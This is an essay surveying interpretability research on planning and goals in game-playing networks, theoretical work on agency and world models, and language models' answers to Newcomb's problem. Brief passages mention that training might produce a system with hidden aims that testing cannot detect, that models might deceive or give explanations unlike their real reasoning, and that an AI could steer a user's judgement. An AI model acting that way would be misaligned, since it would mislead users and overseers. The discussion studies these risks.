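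### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well. Its training was model-free, meaning that it learned only from rewards, without being given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure.

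Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that this network would plan square by square. For each square, they trained a linear probe to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another probe predicted from which direction the agent itself would next step onto the square. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes still did far better than similar ones that read the board directly, so the network must have done most of the predicting.

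The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and some changed after reaching a dead end. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, the predicted routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations by adding the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for the correct first step on the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions.

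| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits redirected the agent about 30% of the time, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance of the short route. The box result in the last layer, 80.6% against 4.1%, is much harder to explain this way. The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples.

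In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the planning procedure from the weights of a similar network. Its activations form 96 grids, or channels, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction from there. The weights extend the route by passing this activation from square to square. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes turn mostly when they have to. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, and another route can then replace it.

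Clearing the stored values in those 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. More impressively, Taufeeque and colleagues used the account to improve the network. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

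This comes close to an explicit theory of how these networks play Sokoban, although 21 channels remain unlabeled. It adds less to what we know about planning, because computer scientists already knew that searching from both ends can be efficient. The networks' design also made them easier to interpret, since it matches activations to squares of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

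### Look-ahead in chess networks

The chess engine Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search. It uses 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should already be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

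For each puzzle, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original position. Copying the square where the third move lands had, on average, an effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares would have lowered it only to about 37%. This comparison leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

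Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they tested only a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later found signs that the network uses information from up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions.

Knowing that the network looks ahead is not enough to predict its move reliably. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favours the winning move but the network outputs a different one. The look-ahead works normally in these positions. Most of the winning moves begin a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead, because its late layers favour safety. When the researchers pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

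Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow whole decisions through BT4, a version of Leela. They trained substitutes for its layers that work like sparse autoencoders, except that each one reproduces a layer's computation rather than its activations. They then altered features one at a time to see which affected a move.

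In the main example, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%.

| Change to the network | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features that carry the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Reverse those three features | 0.7% |
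| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Delete the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The changes to the bishop and rook features have the effects a chess player would expect. The last result is strange because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues think the network overrates defence when the pawn is there. But when they altered two later features that should carry this effect, the probabilities of the relevant moves changed by less than four percentage points, so most of the pawn's influence remains unexplained.

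The 100 most important features for each of BT4's two top-ranked moves overlapped by 7% on average, and by only 1.6% when one move ranked clearly above the other. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. This finding applies to BT4 in general, whereas each traced decision explains a single position. Many features still have no clear meaning.

It's uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plans that a probe can read from plans that affect what a model writes, and finds that the second kind depends on the model's size and design. A powerful probe may also compute a plan itself rather than read one from the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by having its probe predict every step of a route at once, so that it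 can't base later steps on its earlier predictions.

### Many local rules in Othello

In Othello, each move flips one or more lines of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. Their flexible probes classified squares as black, white or empty with 88% to 98% accuracy, which they took as evidence of a world model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines the network and reports that its preferred next move is legal in 99.94% of positions.

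Linear probes reached only 76% to 79% accuracy, but they do much better when the labels are "mine" (the player about to move), "yours" and "empty". As with modular multiplication, the structure was there, but researchers had used the wrong labels. Part of the board can be predicted from the list of moves without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with such predictions and concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with "mine" and "yours".

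OthelloGPT seems to track the board with a large collection of local rules rather than the one short algorithm researchers had hoped to find. Many of its units follow explicit logical rules, according to research that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends. One rule for tracking the board is roughly that if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Some units in the later layers detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and interventions confirmed that the network uses them.

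A short algorithm might still look like this inside a transformer. A game can last 60 moves, and a network with eight layers can't replay it one move at a time, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Even a simple program that checks every square for legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated checks if it ran them all at once. One could test this by seeing whether the same few rules, shifted or rotated, account for most of the units. If they do, there is a short description of what the network does. If each square has its own rules instead, people could write them all down but wouldn't learn much about Othello from the list.

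### A maze network with more than one goal

Plans and boards are easier to look for than goals, because a researcher can compare them with the actual game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is placed elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

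In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, three measurements of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the length of the path, as if the cheese being nearby made the network more likely to go there. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

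They also found 11 channels that track the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. But moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track it in ways that nobody has found.

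The channels are good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is, but I doubt we can tell from these experiments whether it has several goals or a single goal that trades closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner. Either description could fit its behaviour.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more broadly that networks don't encode goals in a way that a probe could detect in general. In its experiment, up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is a fair warning against expecting a universal goal detector. But the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense, and the maze researchers read activations inside one network rather than the weights of many.

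### What every sufficiently capable agent must contain

The results from Sokoban, chess, Othello and the maze describe particular networks, but a theory of agency would have to cover agents that nobody has inspected. The next two results do cover such agents, and people reached both by reasoning about idealised agents rather than by extracting them from trained ones.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They also show how to extract that knowledge from its choices alone. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 30% of the time, and we want to find out that number. We let the robot choose between two tasks:

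- Turn left, then pull the lever 100 times. The robot succeeds if the gate opens at most $k$ times.
- Turn right, then pull the lever 100 times. The robot succeeds if the gate opens more than $k$ times.

If $k$ is 10, a competent robot turns right, and if $k$ is 50, it turns left. An ideal robot switches at exactly 30, because turning right gives it a 54% chance of success when $k = 29$, and turning left gives it a 55% chance when $k = 30$. We can therefore infer from the switching point that the gate opens about 30% of the time. The robot doesn't have to pull the lever, since we only need to see which way it turns. Repeating this for every situation, action and outcome gives a complete table of probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

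The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ the extracted one, then

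$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each pull counts as two steps, one for pulling the lever and one for the outcome, and the turn at the start adds another, so 100 pulls make $n = 201$. For a robot that may be only half as successful as possible ($\delta = 0.5$), the bound is 6.5 percentage points. The error in this example must be smaller, because turning left at $k = 27$ or right at $k = 32$ would leave the robot with less than half the best possible chance, so it has to switch at a value of $k$ from 28 to 32.

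The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, even for agents that often fail, but it is much less useful for rare events. If the gate opened once in 1,000 pulls, the same robot's estimate could be off by 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true value. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal any of the probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes, because it can choose well by knowing which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely.

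A simplified version of the procedure was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. For random choices, $\delta$ has to be below one half. The lever example shows why. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, and then pulls the lever properly, succeeds exactly half the time for every $k$, which is at least half the best possible chance, without knowing anything about the gate.

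The theorem proves that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The procedure recovers a table of probabilities (2,000 for the small test environment) without a law that explains them. By this standard, the transformer that predicted orbits without the law of gravity would presumably have a good world model. The procedure also doesn't reveal the agent's own goals, because the person using it sets the goals.

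It also isn't obvious when anyone would need the procedure, because someone who can run the robot often enough to check that it is competent can usually count how often the gate opens. The procedure is more useful when trials are expensive or dangerous and there are other reasons to trust the agent's skill.

### A causal definition of an agent

The theorem assumes we know which system is the agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to find out, defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

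In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side, the mouse will start going left, provided it has a chance to learn about the change. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe became wider.

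Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which an experimenter changes how actions lead to outcomes, or which outcomes are valuable, and checks which parts of the system adapt. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the results identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Similarly, a trained network with fixed weights is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. The Sokoban network plans, but it is presumably not an agent. It responds to walls and boxes because they are in its input, but it would presumably go on giving the same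 commands if the command for "left" began to move it right.

Richens and colleagues' theorem instead requires an agent to handle new goals in a fixed environment. They note that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. The procedure finds an agent in the diagram of the mouse if there are separate variables for the rules that govern each part, but finds none in essentially the same model without them. It also assumes that some variables represent what an agent values, and it gives only a yes-or-no result. The paper instead proposes a continuous scale, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a goal.

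## Whether extraction could answer foundational questions about agency and value

Kenton and colleagues reached their definition of an agent by reasoning, and nobody has yet read a better one out of a trained network. The hope that extraction could take over part of this work rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A very capable AI system has to handle certain problems well, such as choosing between actions or working out what people want.
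2. A system that handles a problem well contains an implicit answer to it.
3. People can find that answer in the system and write it down.
4. So people don't need an explicit theory before they build the system.

### Agents inside their own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes several problems of this kind by comparing two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and smaller than it, so she can't model it in full detail. The world may contain copies of her, and she can change the way she thinks. Standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei fairly well, but every real agent is in Emmy's position.

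For an agent like Emmy, even a trivial choice is hard to describe in theory. Suppose a program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, knows its own code, and decides by searching for proofs. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so would leave it richer than taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing".

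If $P$ has a proof, the program will find it and take the five. That makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the program did not take the ten. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the program can prove this about itself. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, that is enough for $P$ to have a proof:

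$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Here $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to make this mistake. They argue that people are thinking about agency with the wrong basic concepts, which fail when the agent is part of its world. They think developers who build powerful systems while confused about agency will be in a bad position, and that ordinary work on making systems more capable is unlikely to clear up the confusion.

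Demski and Garrabrant also worry that a massive search for solutions, which is roughly what training is, may turn up a system with aims of its own. Testing can't rule this out. Suppose someone who can't read code needs a program that prints only 1s. Some programs print 1s for an extremely long time before their first 0, and the longest such delay grows faster with the program's length than any computable function. They note that the problem would be easy for someone who could read the code. This favours extraction only if people can read the system before they have to trust it.

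### Competence without an answer

In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant concede that evolution built human brains by brute force, without understanding how agency works. People choose a ten-dollar bill over a five without a theory of what would have happened if they had taken the five, so competence doesn't require an explicit theory. But the theory is still hard to find, even with billions of competent people who can describe their reasoning and answer questions about it. Networks are at least much easier to inspect than brains.

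A system may also handle a problem well without containing an answer to it. A network trained to choose between sums of money could succeed by learning to pick the larger number. That rule is right every time in training, but it doesn't explain how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. Training ensures only what its objective rewards. The first orbit transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but failed to apply the law of gravity, which its training data never required. If everyday tasks don't require a general theory of choice, we have little reason to expect a network that does them well to contain one.

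Competence can also rest on a large collection of local rules, as it seems to in OthelloGPT. Such a collection might even be the correct account of human values. A researcher at ARC, which works on alignment theory, points out that people have long tried to capture morality in a concise set of precise rules, and no set does it well. If people's values consist of many separate concerns, a faithful account of them would be very long, whether a philosopher or a network produced it.

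### How much of a network people can read

Nobody expects the best strategy for Go to fit on a page, even though the rules do. Similarly, a network that is useful because it knows more than people do may contain more than anyone can understand. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah as saying that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on a 2020 study of image networks, is now much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that people can study a network's neurons (the individual units in its layers) without a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. The most famous neuron that had seemed to mix unrelated things was in an image network and responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames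 and the faces of foxes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Cammarata calls the usual pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops related branches during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

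In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. A preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

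Other studies support parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

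Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may function differently in combination with other neurons.

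Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a list of their meanings is not yet a theory, because people would still have to find out how those meanings combine into a judgement. One common kind of neuron tracks very specific feelings, such as the righteousness of someone whose bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Hundreds of thousands of such entries would make a good dictionary of human concerns, but would not explain how the entries work together. In the chess network BT4, researchers could name the feature for White's pawn on g2 but could not explain most of its effect on the move.

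There may be no extraction method that works on every network. The ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs in any feasible amount of time. Inspecting a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. ARC therefore wants to watch structure appear during training instead of searching for it afterwards. Ordinary training has no obvious reason to scramble anything, so this is more of an obstacle to guaranteeing that extraction will work than to extraction in typical cases.

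### Natural abstractions

The main reason to expect readable answers is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but almost all that matters about them to someone across the room is the temperature, the pressure and a few other quantities. Wentworth proposes that for most things in the physical world, a small summary contains nearly everything relevant at a distance. He also proposes that human concepts are mostly such summaries, and that a wide range of learners, including neural networks, will arrive at the same ones.

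Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have made part of this precise. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, and let $\Lambda$ be a summary that meets two conditions:

- Anyone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$.
- Anyone can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone.

For example, let $X_1$ be the first 10,000 flips of a bent coin and $X_2$ the next 10,000. The coin's bias very nearly meets both conditions. Either half is enough to estimate the bias to within about one percentage point, and for someone who already knows the bias, seeing one half doesn't improve predictions of the other.

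Suppose another learner uses a different summary, $\Lambda'$, which also meets both conditions. Given $\Lambda$, the two halves are independent, yet either one is enough to work out $\Lambda'$. Independent halves can always give the same value of $\Lambda'$ only if $\Lambda$ determines that value. By the same argument, $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$. The learners may write their summaries differently, but the summaries contain the same information. If a concept such as "tree" meets these conditions, a network that has such a summary of trees must have the same one people do.

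The evidence that networks converge is encouraging but limited. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained image networks of various designs to withstand deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. As the changes got larger, the networks' internal representations became very similar, according to Technology Networks' *Attacking Neural Networks Could Lead to a Better Understanding of AI*. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT found that better language models organised their data more like image models did, but the similarity was still only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

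These results concern pictures and ordinary objects, not agency or values. Networks also learn mostly from text and images that people made, so they may share human concepts because they copied them from people. Such copying would weaken the evidence for the hypothesis, but it would still help anyone trying to read human concepts out of a network.

However, shared concepts don't guarantee shared priorities. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma presumably both have the concepts of love and freedom, yet they ranked the two differently after training on the same comparisons. Similarly, we could find exactly our concept of a choice in a network and still not learn which choices are rational.

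### Newcomb's problem

For decades, philosophers have argued about rational choice using Newcomb's problem. A being that is very good at predicting people offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The being has already filled the boxes. You can take just the second box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing).

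Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, and taking both always gives you $1,000 more than taking one, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you should expect if you learn that you are going to take it. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, the expected winnings in dollars are

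$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. Functional decision theory, which is newer, also recommends it. Under this theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you.

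Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss one argument against causal decision theory, which is that its followers tend to end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. In a 2020 survey, about 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes, the most popular answer, while the general public splits about evenly.

Language models, by contrast, strongly favor one-boxing. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to one-box. In early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models, and all seven one-boxed. The post suggests they may do so because one-boxing is correct, because it is more common in online writing about decision theory, or because it sounds more thoughtful to the people who rate answers. Until we know which explanation is right,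 the models' agreement is weak evidence that one-boxing is rational.

The post then reduced the large prize to $1,001. Two models switched to taking both boxes, one declined to answer, and the other four still took one. The post suggests that the models that kept their answer were more principled. But with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers now expect about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010, so all three theories recommend taking both. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok worked out roughly these amounts and still took one box. It may have learned the rule "one-box in Newcomb's problem" rather than a theory that implies it.

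The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself has a similar structure. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Causal theory recommends defecting, and the other two theories generally recommend cooperating. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes pilot tests in which models cooperated with a copy less often than they one-boxed, so their answers may not reflect a consistent decision theory.

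A little training can also change the answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on the twin prisoner's dilemma. Training took 16 of its answers at a time and scored each one against the other 15. If eight cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average −0.07 points and the defectors 1.07, so training makes defection more common, even though each answer would score 1 point if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected. The scoring holds the other answers fixed while evaluating each one, as a causal decision theorist would.

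After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On 130 multiple-choice questions about its attitudes, 24 answers moved from the evidential view to the causal one, and two moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

If people could have read Kimi's implicit decision theory perfectly, they would presumably have found one theory before the training and a somewhat different one afterwards. Both readings would have been accurate, but neither would show how a rational agent should choose. An experiment wouldn't settle that question either, because causal and evidential theorists already agree about how much money each kind of person wins, but disagree about whether winning it shows that the choice was rational.

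Extraction could still help if it turned up an argument or theory that nobody had considered. Philosophers could then examine it on its merits, much as mathematicians proved the knot theorem without relying on the network that had helped them decide where to look.

### Grammar and moral judgement

People also make good judgements without being able to state the theory behind them. English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, though few could give the rule. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared moral theory to the study of grammar, in which a linguist looks for principles that reproduce a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. He suggested that a moral theorist can similarly begin by looking for principles that reproduce people's considered judgements about justice. He expected these principles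 to go well beyond everyday moral rules, just as a serious grammar goes beyond what children learn at school.

Linguists have made a lot of progress, but *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) still leaves many questions open after more than 1,800 pages. Although language models now write grammatical English almost without error, the standard grammars still come from linguists studying sentences, not from examining trained networks.

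Moral theory has progressed much less. The legal scholar John Mikhail has written explicit rules for a family of dilemmas about runaway trolleys. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most also think it is wrong to push someone in front of the trolley to save the five. Mikhail's rules depend on whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. They fit people's judgements about these cases quite well, but most moral questions fall outside this family of dilemmas. The model from the Moral Machine data needs about 210 weights for an almost equally narrow set of dilemmas.

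Rawls also thought morality differs from other subjects because people who see the principles behind their moral judgements may decide to change the judgements, even if the principles fit them perfectly. Someone might discover a consistent preference for saving doctors over cleaners and be ashamed of it. Astronomers, by contrast, can't change how the planets move if they dislike a correct theory of them. Rawls called the state in which principles and judgements come to support each other reflective equilibrium.

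An account of values extracted from a network could give people a much better starting point for this process. It couldn't replace the process, because people also want to know which of their judgements to give up, and behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish values from mistakes.

### Systems that state the theory themselves

People can ask an AI system to write a theory instead of searching its network for one. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of major open problems in mathematics, including the combinatorial invariance conjecture for permutations. People could use the results without understanding the models. Because the questions were precise, anyone with the right training can check each step, and a simple program can check a proof when it is written in a formal language.

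In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a more general version of this idea, called agentic interpretability, in which a language model acts as a teacher. During a conversation, the model learns what the user knows and adjusts its explanations to fill the gaps, while the user asks questions and comes to understand the model better. The researchers hope people could learn concepts this way that no person has yet. A model that could discuss AlphaZero's bishop puzzle with a grandmaster might have explained what it had in common with the other puzzles.

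Kim and colleagues accept that conversation gives a less complete account of a model than inspection does, and that it suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive people. A model's explanations to a user may also differ from how it reaches its answers. This matters less for chess, because new puzzles can show whether the student has learned something useful. But no one has a set of correct answers for testing the student on a question such as what an agent is.

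In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) measure how well models reason about questions like these. They note that models are typically worse at tasks whose answers nobody can verify by experiment or proof. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on their index, and they estimate that a perfect reasoner would score about 91.

One part of the index contains 407 decision theory questions with correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Another 130 questions concern attitudes, such as whether to one-box. Epoch AI, which publishes the results, leaves these out of its scores because they have no objectively correct answers. A model can therefore reason almost perfectly about such problems and still leave us no way to grade its choice between decision theories.

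People can often judge an argument even when they can't verify its conclusion. The largest part of the index tests models on this, using expert quality ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people rated them separately and then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours in total. Their ratings agreed well compared with those of people and models. But one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score mostly means that a model agrees with that researcher.

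Foundational questions are harder to hand over to an AI system than open problems in mathematics because much of the difficulty is in stating them precisely. A system could propose a definition of an embedded agent and prove that every agent meeting it takes a ten-dollar bill over a five-dollar bill. A program could check the proof, and people would have much less theory to invent, but they would still have to judge whether the definition describes what they meant by an agent. They could try it on cases they feel sure about, and the system could help by looking for cases where it gives absurd results.

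For values, the ARC researcher describes a way to postpone some of these judgements. Guided by its user's current preferences, an AI system would help the user stay safe and learn about the world, and leave hard questions to the user's future self. Such a system wouldn't need a finished theory of value. But its developers would have to make sure it improves the world by the user's eventual judgement instead of influencing the user to judge the world favourably. Nobody yet knows how to train a system to do that reliably.
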